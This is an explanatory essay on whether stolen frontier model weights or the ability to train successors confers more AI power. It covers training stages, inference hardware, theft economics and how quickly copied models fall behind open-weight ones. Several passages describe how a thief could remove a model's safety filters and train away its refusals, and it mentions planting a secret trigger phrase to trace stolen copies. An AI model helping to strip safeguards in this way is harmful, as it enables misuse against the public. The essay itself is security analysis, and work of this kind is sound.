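# Whether AI power lies in a model's weights or in the capacity to train its successors

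## A trained model and the ability to train the next one

A frontier AI model is one at the level of the most capable models in existence, whether or not its developer has released it. Once trained, the model is a computer file containing its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can use the model. Producing the file takes far more, because a developer needs large stocks of chips, carefully prepared data, training software, and research teams who know how to put these together. Together, these make up the developer's training capacity.

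People who work on AI security disagree about whether power depends more on having a trained model's weights or on being able to train the next model. Some think the weights have lasting value, because a thief who copies them gets the result of the whole development effort at once. Others think the weights lose value within months as newer models appear, and that lasting advantage belongs to whoever can keep training successors. The answer affects what a government or company should guard and how much it should expect a rival to gain from stealing the weights.

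### How developers make a frontier model

Today's leading models are neural networks, layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is called a weight. When someone types a question, software turns the text into numbers and passes them through the layers, multiplying by the weight at each connection. A language model's output is a prediction of the next piece of text. An algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the model's predictions with the right answers and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the errors. RAND, an American research organisation, described weights in 2024 as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities.

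Training a model starts with data. Developers collect text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and convert the rest into a form the model can learn from. The model then learns to predict this material, a stage called pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months, and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot about language and the world but is not yet much use as an assistant.

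Post-training turns the base model into something people want to use. Part of it continues the same kind of learning on smaller, chosen datasets, such as a collection of medical images. Another part is reinforcement learning (RL), where the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from people who say which of two answers they prefer, or from an automatic check. If the task is to write a program, for example, the training software runs the program and tests whether it works. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model does what they want. Post-training uses less compute (the processing power of AI chips) than pretraining, but it requires a lot of skilled labour.

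The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more pretraining. This matters for theft because more of a model's quality now comes from a stage that depends on specialised tasks, scoring systems and staff, and because the same model performs better for a holder who has the compute to run it longer on each problem.

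A description of the stages leaves out much of the cost, because developers run many experiments before they commit to a final training run. They try designs at small scale or remove one component to see what it contributed, and most of these models never reach a customer. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, reported $5.6 million of compute for the final run of its V3 model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, points out that this figure excluded the earlier research and experiments, and that outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the hardware total covers machines that the company keeps and uses again after a single run. But much of the debate is about that difference, since someone who copied the V3 file would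 have had the output of the run without the machines.

### What a thief can copy

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, roughly the capacity of a portable hard drive. Copying it costs almost nothing compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading system from scratch. Unlike most stolen technology, a stolen copy works exactly as well as the original, and the thief can use it without setting up a factory or working out how it was built.

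Running a finished model to get answers or actions is called inference. It doesn't change the weights, and it needs much less hardware than training, though the largest models still need a lot. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, lets anyone download that model's weights but recommends running it on a cluster of 64 or more AI chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on how countries could cope with losing access to foreign AI, cites this recommendation in concluding that having the weights is "necessary but not sufficient" for a national fallback.

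The weights file does not contain the training data, the training code, or the records of failed experiments. It also lacks the rest of the product that customers use. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters for harmful content. Developers also build separate software that lets a model plan and carry out long tasks. A thief with only the weights would have to replace whichever of these the intended use required, but could do without the filters.

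When someone copies a model's weights, the owner keeps the original and both can use the model at full strength. A chip, by contrast, can be in only one data centre, and while one company is using it for a training run, nobody else can. The same is true of the electricity that powers it. Research teams are less fixed than chips because people change employers, but a rival that hires a few researchers does not reproduce the team they left, including its working habits and its memory of what went wrong. Data and training code fall somewhere between weights and chips, because they are also files. So does research know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads.

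So someone can steal a developer's model without stealing its lead. After the theft, the developer still has all its chips and employees, but it no longer has exclusive access to the model.

### The public record of theft

As of early December 2026, no company or government appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a leading laboratory's frontier weights.

Several incidents involving AI designs, trade secrets or code could be confused with the theft of model weights, but none establishes that anyone took a frontier model's weights. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* reports that intruders compromised OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, exposing details of how the company designed its systems, and that US prosecutors charged a former Google employee in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. International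 Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code in September 2026 during security testing.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is even easier to mistake for weight theft. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse China-based AI companies of distilling American frontier models. A company that does this never holds the original model's weights. It collects the model's answers and has to train its own model on them, so it needs some training capacity from the start.

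The absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that the laboratories could prevent one. RAND grades the protection of weights on a five-level scale, and in December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that this level may stop criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic disputed the assessments because RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. But *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's own August risk report, its safeguards were not meant to handle sophisticated insiders or state attackers using previously unknown flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer met that standard of protection.

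A theft may also have happened and stayed secret. Copying a model leaves the original file in place, so the owner might not notice, and a government that had obtained a rival's best model would have good reason to keep quiet. There is no known case in which researchers could observe what a thief did with a stolen frontier model and how long it stayed useful, so people on both sides of the debate have to rely on indirect evidence.

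### The case for the weights and the case for training capacity

The case for the weights is that a rival who takes one file gains the result of years of work and all the money behind it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls the weights the end product of the entire investment in a model, so that a thief can reproduce the model's capabilities while "bypassing the underlying research entirely". The agenda warns that such a theft could erase potentially years of technological advantage. It also warns of a risk unrelated to competition. Many of the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests are in the weights, so someone who holds the file could remove them and distribute the altered model.

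The Cipher Brief article focuses on the theft of models that developers have built but not released. A rival can often buy access to a public model, so it gains less by stealing one. An internal model may be more advanced than anything on sale. According to the article, a thief would use one immediately in military and cyber operations, and also to help build the next generation of models.

Someone could have accepted this case in 2024 and still thought that stealing GPT-4, then a well-known OpenAI model, would do little for the Chinese state without the recipe behind it. On that view, the dangerous theft would be of a later, much more capable model, and until that model exists, protecting the recipe is more urgent. Advocates of guarding the weights and advocates of guarding the recipe may therefore disagree less about principle than about when the weights become the more urgent thing to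 protect.

The case for training capacity starts from the fact that frontier models keep improving, so a thief who cannot train new models falls behind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better methods have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, while the compute developers use to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Together, these amount to a fifteenfold annual increase in "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for better methods. If those rates held, a developer whose model was stolen could, a year later, be training with more than ten times the effective compute used for the stolen model. These figures don't measure how much more capable the new model would be, and the estimate for methods is based on language models from 2012 to 2023, so it may not describe current progress well.

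The RAND paper contrasts the two assets more sharply than most. A stolen weights file gives what it calls "immediate, deployable capability". The holder can run the model, adapt it with further training, and get value from it without doing any research. A stolen algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or design know-how that makes models better or cheaper to build, provides no working model, but it gives the holder an advantage that applies to successive generations of models. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of scoring answers by people's preferences. A rival who had learned its core techniques before they were published would have had nothing to deploy, but could have improved every large language model it later trained. The paper therefore judges certain insights to be, in some respects, strategically more valuable than any single model.

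That is good but partial support for the training-capacity side, because an insight is only one part of training capacity. The same paper stresses that a stolen recipe is valuable only to an actor with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, though an actor without them might sell it to someone better equipped. Using stolen weights requires much less. The recipe therefore stays useful for longer but to fewer thieves, and a small state or a criminal group might reasonably prefer the weights.

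### Using a model now and keeping up later

Much of the argument becomes clearer after asking separately what a holder of the weights can do now and whether that holder can stay near the frontier. The first question calls for measuring the exclusive edge, which is the capability the copied model gives its holder beyond what the holder could otherwise build or download. The second calls for measuring the gap to the frontier, or how far the copied model has fallen behind the newest one.

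Let C be the capability of the copied model, A the capability of the best model that the holder could get without the theft, and F the capability of the frontier. The exclusive edge is then C − A, and the gap to the frontier is F − C. Capability has no agreed unit, so these expressions are more a way to keep track of the comparisons than to measure them. C stays roughly fixed, apart from what the holder can add by further training, while A and F both tend to rise and can do so at different speeds. If the leading developers advance quickly and keep their new models to themselves, while the models that anyone can download barely improve, the gap grows but the holder keeps its edge over everyone else without access. If the frontier stalls and free alternatives catch up with it, the copied model is as good as any in the world but gives its holder no special advantage.

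A also depends on who steals the model. A stolen model may add little for a company that already trains models close to the frontier. It could give a large edge to a government that has data centres but no serious AI developer of its own, because that government would otherwise be limited to models it can download or rent.

Whether the weights or the capacity to train successors matters more depends on what the holder wants to do. Early in December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, and according to Faisal the agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock once they can. A state that wanted to read such an archive might need a sufficiently capable model only once, so a better model released the following spring would matter little to it. A company that wants to sell the best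 AI service every year, or a military that expects its opponent's systems to keep improving, would soon need a better model than the one it has. This distinction weakens if a stolen model can do AI research, because it could then be used to build its successor.

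## What the weights alone let a holder do, and what running them takes

### Private use, further tuning and early access

Most people who use a frontier model send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can read them, block an answer or close the account. The developer can't do any of this to someone who runs a copied model on their own chips, and can't retire that copy or raise its price.

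The limits on rented models show up even in routine testing. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, includes results on 80 coding tasks, some of them related to cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten because of its safeguards against cyber misuse. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one, and on 13 others its safeguards triggered a fallback in place of the model's normal response. Someone who stole the weights would avoid the developer's separate filters and could train away the refusals built into the model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short list of possible motives, Banerjee expects attackers to do this and use the modified model for mass surveillance or weapons development.

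The holder can also train the model for its own ordinary purposes. An intelligence service might tune the model on intercepted messages it would never send to a foreign company. Some of the software for this is free if the model's design is known. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced one program for running Kimi K3 and another for reinforcement learning on it, both available on the day Moonshot released the weights.

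If the stolen model is unreleased, the thief could also use its abilities before most potential targets know about them or have the same model to help defend themselves. In *Security Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) imagines such a theft, in which China steals the leading American company's most advanced model in early 2027.

### The software that the file leaves out

Open-weight releases give some idea of how hard it is for outsiders to get a very large model working. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), and its design differs from that of most earlier models. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (vLLM, 2026) describes the work needed to support it in vLLM, a free program for running language models.

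Some of Kimi K3's layers store a record of every token (a word or piece of a word) so far, while most keep a fixed-size summary and overwrite it as they go. The engineers had to redesign vLLM's memory management to handle both. They also wrote new low-level code for the chips, a program to put conversations into the exact format Kimi K3 requires, and another to separate its output into reasoning, answers and requests to use tools.

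The company Inferact then trained a small draft model that guesses several tokens ahead for Kimi K3 to check. This raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens per second on 16 chips. A draft model of this kind is a separate file, so someone who stole only the main model could still run that model but would have to train a new draft model to get the same speed.

Moonshot helped with much of this. vLLM's preview of the work (2026) thanked the company for sharing details of the architecture before the release and for contributing code. Umans, a cloud operator, served Kimi K3 on the first day without such help. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* says the company had only the public download, and credits vLLM and SGLang, which already supported the model. This case shows that outsiders can run a huge model quickly when suitable software exists. Someone who stole a secret model's weights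 might also have to write or steal that software.

Rushed work can also make a model worse without stopping it from running. Baseten's *Kimi K3 is here. Try it now* warns that engineers who hurry to support a new model often introduce bugs that lower its performance. The vLLM team occasionally saw Kimi K3 request a tool in a format that its parser didn't expect, so the request came out empty. Moonshot's partners can check their work with a test suite built for this. A thief could compare a stolen public model with the rented version, but would have nothing to compare an unreleased model with.

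Agent software, the separate software a model uses for long tasks, looks easier to replace. On a coding test called DeepSWE, Kimi K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's own agent program and 67.3 with a simple public one. On Moonshot's in-house coding test, it scored 73.7 with Anthropic's agent program and 72.9 with Moonshot's. But Moonshot expected outsiders to use Kimi K3 with many different programs, and a model trained only for use inside one company might depend more on that company's tools.

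The holder of stolen weights also gets none of the developer's later updates, such as fixes for weaknesses or training on newer information. But public software for running models keeps improving. After DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems, found that ways of running it improved almost daily. A thief whose model resembled a public one could use improvements like these for free.

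### Missing designs and unfamiliar chips

A thief might have the weights but no description of the architecture, meaning how the layers fit together and what each one calculates. In an online forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one reply pointed out that a weights file normally lists its blocks of numbers with their sizes, and often with informative names. If the model used a standard activation function, a simple formula applied inside each layer, the thief could try the common ones and see which worked best.

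Another respondent estimated that reconstruction would take one person anywhere from many months to millions of years, depending on how many new ideas the model contained. The upper figure is a guess. But the same person recalled that getting Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even with a paper describing the design and a faulty version of the code.

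Kimi K3 would have been hard to run from its weights alone. The sizes of its blocks would reveal a lot about the layout, but not the rule by which most of its layers update their summaries. It also uses an uncommon activation function called SiTU, so someone trying standard ones might never find it. Even engineers who knew the formula had to add support for SiTU to one of vLLM's fast methods for running compressed models. Until they did, the program used a slower method.

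Both people in the forum discussion noted that a thief who can reach the weights can probably reach some of the code as well. Any server that answers requests with the model needs code to run it. Missing architecture details are therefore a serious obstacle mainly when someone obtains the weights file alone, for example from a backup.

A model can also run poorly on hardware that its code hasn't been tuned for. Kimi K3 runs poorly on Hopper, an older generation of NVIDIA chips. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes this partly to the model's size but mostly to a lack of tuned code. NVIDIA reported that its newer GB300 system did up to 15 times as much work per unit of power as a Hopper system when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much when running Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is larger, so software doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, a thief with older chips and a model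 that nobody else was working on could expect similar trouble.

A model built for one company's chips can run on another's if engineers rewrite the code. For example, Kimi K3 runs on both NVIDIA and AMD chips. Anyone who stole a model that Google runs on its in-house chips would have more rewriting to do. The work could take months and leave the model running somewhat slower, but a competent state programme would probably succeed.

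### How much work a given number of chips can do

A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes. Someone stealing it over a connection of one gigabit per second would need about four and a half hours to copy it. These numbers are illustrative, but the file size is about the same as the one assumed in Dean's forecast.

A model's file size depends on the number of parameters and the number of bits used to store each one. Kimi K3 has more parameters than the illustrative model but a smaller file, which the cloud company Hyperstack measured at 1.56 terabytes. The file is smaller because Moonshot trained the model to work with most of its weights stored at about four bits, or half a byte, each. A thief could compress the illustrative model to about one terabyte in the same way, but it might lose some quality because its developer didn't train it to work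 with four-bit weights.

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. NVIDIA's GB300 has 288 gigabytes per chip, according to SemiAnalysis, an AI hardware research firm. Seven chips could just hold a 2,000-gigabyte model, and eight would leave about 300 gigabytes for the conversations in progress. At eight chips per copy, 1,000 chips could hold 125 copies and 100,000 could hold 12,500.

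That is the largest number of copies, but running fewer would use the chips better, because one copy can serve many requests at once and does so more efficiently when spread over more chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists 20.7 terabytes of memory for a rack of 72 GB300 chips. With one copy of the illustrative model loaded, about 90 per cent of the memory would be free for conversations, compared with 13 per cent on eight chips.

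Speed improves too. A busy system must read nearly all the weights from memory each time it produces the next token for its users. Reading two terabytes takes about 3.5 milliseconds at the rack's peak rate of 576 terabytes per second, compared with 31 milliseconds on eight of the same chips.

A more useful estimate is how many separate tasks the chips could work on at once. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays real sessions of AI agents fixing software and counts how many agents a system can run at once before responses become too slow. NVIDIA reported 57.5 agents per GB300 chip with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the slowest permitted speed, which NVIDIA gives as 30 tokens per second and Artificial Analysis as 20. The figure for the older H200, a Hopper chip, was 1.4.

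DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and runs partly in four-bit numbers, so the illustrative model would probably support fewer agents. The table's second estimate crudely allows for this by cutting the GB300 figure to a third.

| Illustrative estimate | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Most copies held in memory (GB300) | 125 | 12,500 |
| Agents at once, at the published rate (GB300) | 57,500 | 5.75 million |
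| Agents at once, at a third of that rate (GB300) | about 19,000 | about 1.9 million |
| Agents at once, at the published rate (H200) | 1,400 | 140,000 |

The H200 row may be too low, because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system for the test while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself. The figures in every row also depend on the type of work. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of GB200 and GB300 chips, running a one-trillion-parameter model, could produce 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of input per request. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is common in long coding sessions, the estimate fell to 500 million.

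Small installations can also do much worse than these figures suggest. The cloud company Lambda ran Kimi K3 on 16 of NVIDIA's B200 chips and served 32 requests at once, or two per chip, at about nine tokens per second per request. That is far below 57 agents per chip, though the test used a fixed load and so doesn't show the most the chips could do.

Whatever the right number per chip, the amount of work a holder can do grows roughly in proportion to the number of chips. Storing extra copies of the file doesn't increase it. If the thief has 1,000 chips and the developer has 100,000 of the same kind, both can get equally good answers, but the developer can get about a hundred times as many.

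Chips also cost far more than storage. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) uses rental prices of $2.26 to $3.00 an hour for the B300, a close relative of the GB300. At those prices, renting 1,000 chips for a year costs about $20 million to $26 million, and renting 100,000 costs $2.0 billion to $2.6 billion. It costs much less to try out a single copy, and Hyperstack got Kimi K3 working for $64 an hour.

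### What a thief could earn

Banerjee doubts that a thief could make much money by selling public access to a stolen model. A state such as Russia has fewer chips than OpenAI and can't spread its costs over as many customers, so it would struggle to match OpenAI's prices. If the stolen model was unreleased and better than anything on sale, the developer could respond by releasing its own best model.

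A thief might be able to undercut the developer's prices even with somewhat higher running costs, because the thief has no research costs to recover. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT models sell at a gross margin of about 50 per cent, which would leave room for lower prices. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of running Kimi K3 at $0.10 per million tokens at the rental rates of the largest cloud companies and $0.14 at retail rates, so paying retail would not use up that margin. But the developer could cut its prices too, and few businesses would send their data to a service built on stolen weights.

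A public service would also be easy to trace. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react in a particular way to a secret phrase, then type the phrase into any suspicious service. Being caught could harm a government's diplomatic relations, and the developer would probably tighten its security against the next attempt.

The thief could sell the file. Banerjee thinks another state might pay more than $100 million, but doubts that the weights are worth so much when good open-weight models are only a few months behind. A buyer could instead download Kimi K3 for free and spend the $100 million on renting 1,000 chips for about four or five years. The thief also can't easily promise a buyer exclusive access, since the thief keeps a copy and can sell it again.

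How far open-weight models push down the price of a stolen model depends on what the buyer wants to do. In Moonshot's published results, its open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, against 88.0 for Claude Fable 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Kimi K3 scored 43.5 without tools, and Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3. A buyer who wanted a model only for command-line work would have little reason to pay for a stolen copy of Claude Fable 5.

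A wish for secrecy doesn't change this much by itself, because an open-weight model running on private chips is just as secret. A buyer should pay more only if it needs both secrecy and something that open-weight models can't do. Banerjee's point about tracing applies less here, because the developer can't type the secret phrase into a model that the buyer uses only internally. The theft could still be discovered in other ways, and in Dean's scenario the American government learns of it within a month.

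Banerjee's main exception is an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, and he suspects that one without this ability may be less worth stealing. That seems too narrow, because an unreleased model that was unusually good at finding software flaws could be valuable to an intelligence service even if it contributed nothing to AI research. The developer could release the model so that defenders had it too, but it might be unwilling to release a model it had held back as too dangerous, and a release wouldn't undo earlier break-ins. The buyer also wouldn't need many chips. Even at the lower rate in the table, one rack of 72 chips could run more than a thousand agents for less than $2 million a year at SemiAnalysis's prices.

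## How quickly a fixed model falls behind

A stolen model can do as much a year after the theft as it could on the first day. But other models keep improving, so it falls further behind the frontier and has fewer abilities that other models lack.

### The growing gap and the shrinking edge

As before, C is the capability of the copied model, A that of the best model the holder could otherwise have, and F that of the frontier. Write F₀ and A₀ for the levels of F and A on the day of the theft. If the frontier rises by v_F points a month, then after t months:

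gap to the frontier = (F₀ − C) + v_F × t

A copy of the best existing model starts with no gap (F₀ − C = 0), so its gap at any later time is the frontier's speed multiplied by the time elapsed. The gap grows as long as the frontier advances.

The exclusive edge shrinks as the followers improve, and it ends when they reach the copied model. If they gain v_A points a month:

length of the exclusive edge = (C − A₀) ÷ v_A

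In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. This suggests that models improve by two points a month. At that rate, a thief who stole an unreleased model three months ahead of the best public one would have a model 6 points above the public frontier and 14 points above the best open-weight model. Open-weight models would catch up with it in seven months.

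The table follows this example, using round numbers close to Epoch's scores for spring 2026. The copied model scores 164 throughout.

| Months since theft | Best open-weight model | Best public closed model | Best unreleased model | Copy's gap to the frontier | Copy's exclusive edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 158 | 164 | 0 | 14 |
| 3 | 156 | 164 | 170 | 6 | 8 |
| 7 | 164 | 172 | 178 | 14 | 0 |
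| 12 | 174 | 182 | 188 | 24 | none |

After three months, anyone who can rent the best closed model has something as good as the fixed model. For the next four months, the fixed model's holder has an edge only over users limited to models they can download, such as a government that American developers refuse to serve.

As long as the followers improve as fast as the frontier, the length of the edge doesn't depend on the points used to measure capability. It equals the unreleased model's three-month lead plus the followers' four-month lag, or seven months. An error of one month in the measured lag therefore changes the length of the edge by one month.

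### What counts as catching up

Epoch's scores for individual models imply progress slower than two points a month in that period. The best closed score rose from 154.2 in December 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro) to 159.4 in April 2026 (GPT-5.5 Pro). Over roughly the same period, the best open-weight score rose from 146.5 (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 151.6 (Kimi K2.6). Both gained about 5 points in four and a half months, which supports the assumption that followers keep pace. But at that speed, it takes about seven months to make up 8 points.

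The mismatch comes largely from Epoch's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the index. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When they instead required the open model to have a higher score, the average lag grew from four months to six.

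The 5 per cent rule counts two models as tied when it is unclear which is better, so it tends to give shorter lags. Six months seems the better figure for someone who wants to know when a downloadable model will replace a stolen one, and using it would lengthen the advantage in the example from seven months to nine.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, gives a rough check. It scores 150 on the index, and the first open-weight model to pass that score appears to have been Kimi K2.6, on 20 April 2026. GLM-5.1 had come within a tenth of a point two weeks earlier. Someone who stole GPT-5 at its launch would therefore have had a better model than any open-weight one for about eight months. These scores are uncertain by several points, though, and Kimi K2.5 had already reached 148.2 in January, so that advantage may have ended sooner.

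After the same theft, the gap to the frontier keeps growing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 by 11 November 2026. After fifteen months, a copy of GPT-5 was then 24 points behind, and most of that gap had opened since April. The frontier gained more than two points a month from April, so the speed in the worked example was about right for the rest of the year, though too fast for early 2026.

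### Other measurements of the lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

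Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Measurements made on release day therefore make open models look closer than they usually are. Epoch's daily average avoids this problem. A stolen model's edge also ends suddenly, on the day a good enough model becomes available to download, so the formula can only estimate how long the edge typically lasts.

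Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. It counted two models as equal if their scores were within one point. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

China's average lag of seven months looks odd beside the three months that Epoch AI reported for open-weight models in October 2025, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. The difference is probably partly because some of the best open-weight models were American. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was 71 days behind at its release by Raschka's count, which shortened the open-weight lag but not China's. A state choosing between a stolen model and its own industry's best should therefore look at the national figure, unless it is willing to download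 foreign models.

The lag also depends on the task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, assessed the previous version, GLM-5.2, released in June. It found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, but its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier, so GLM-5.2 was less far behind in cybersecurity than it was overall.

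*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from testing GLM-5.2 on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one of these, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

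Claude Mythos Preview is the nearest thing to a real test of how long an unreleased model keeps its edge. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model could build complete, sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that anyone could now download a model, GLM-5.3, with strong abilities of the same kind. Someone who stole Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement would therefore have had at most about five months before something similar was freely available. A thief who took it earlier, during Anthropic's internal testing, would have had longer. GLM-5.3 may still be worse than Mythos Preview at harder attacks. Anthropic also sells closed models, so it has an interest in stressing the dangers of open ones.

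### Why index scores can mislead

Developers can tune a model towards public benchmarks because they know what those tests contain. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and gives such tuning as a plausible reason. The online analysis *How far behind are open models?* found much the same trend on public and private tests, but concluded that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

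The private results may exaggerate the lag, however. To keep their questions secret from a Chinese developer, testers often run its model on another company's servers. If that company has set the model up badly, the score will be too low. AISI's results could have a similar bias, since its researchers did no special tuning to improve the open models' performance. The true lag probably lies somewhere between the public and private figures.

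Closed models can also be better than their published scores. Developers keep some models private, and both Epoch and Raschka warn that their comparisons miss these. Safeguards can also lower a score. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) notes that Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as deployed systems, including the fallbacks that take over when a safeguard triggers. A thief who removed the safeguards might have a somewhat better model than the index suggests.

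Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that a single number for the gap doesn't show which capabilities the models cover. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he says he expects open models to stay close behind in coding, where there is a lot of public data and software can check the answers automatically. A stolen model might therefore lose its edge in programming well before it did in some other fields.

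Old benchmarks can also hide progress, because once most models score near the top, a large improvement barely raises the score. SemiAnalysis used different tests for different periods and set the best result in each to 100. By that measure, DeepSeek V3 came within 1.4 points of GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o.

Mozilla measured the lag using data from METR rather than benchmark percentages. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that AI models can complete half the time. Mozilla estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, but that their task length was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates held, open models would match today's best closed model in about three months and overtake the closed frontier within a year. Extending the trends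 very far would be rash, because Mozilla campaigns for open technology and open models have been catching up for years without taking the lead. Still, the calculation shows how much the duration of a lead depends on how fast the followers improve.

### GPT-5 as a short-lived asset

Developers face the same ageing problem with models they paid to build. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for about four months, from its release on 7 August 2025 to the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI took in about $6 billion in that time and spent about $4 billion on the compute to serve its users. That left a gross profit of about $2 billion, less than the roughly $5 billion it had spent on research and development (R&D) in the four months before the launch.

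At that rate of profit, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months as the flagship to cover the $5 billion. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Sevilla and his colleagues compare frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure", whose owners have to earn their money back before something better arrives.

These are estimates from press reports and statements by OpenAI and its staff. The company doesn't publish accounts for each model, so the revenue covers everything it sold in those months, including older models and ChatGPT subscriptions. The authors assumed that revenue grew smoothly from just over $1 billion in July to about $1.7 billion in December, and that inference spending rose in line with revenue through the year. In March 2026 they revised the study, raising their estimate of inference costs and removing the compute for free users from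 sales and marketing.

The gross profit leaves out salaries, marketing and offices. With those included, OpenAI roughly broke even before counting R&D, and its revenue-sharing deal with Microsoft probably pushed it into a loss.

The R&D figure is the hardest to estimate. It counts spending from April 2025, when OpenAI released its o3 model, so it leaves out earlier work on reasoning models that probably helped GPT-5. But some of the $5 billion will also have helped later models. Including GPT-5.2's first three months raises gross profit to about $4 billion and R&D to more than $7 billion. The authors thought another three months might bring the total to break-even.

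This is good evidence that a company can't rely on one model for long, at least while its competitors keep improving theirs. It supports the view that commercial power lies in training capacity. It is weaker evidence about a thief who isn't selling anything. OpenAI replaced GPT-5 because customers could switch to something better, but an intelligence service using a stolen copy in private has no customers to lose.

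### Lower standing, same abilities

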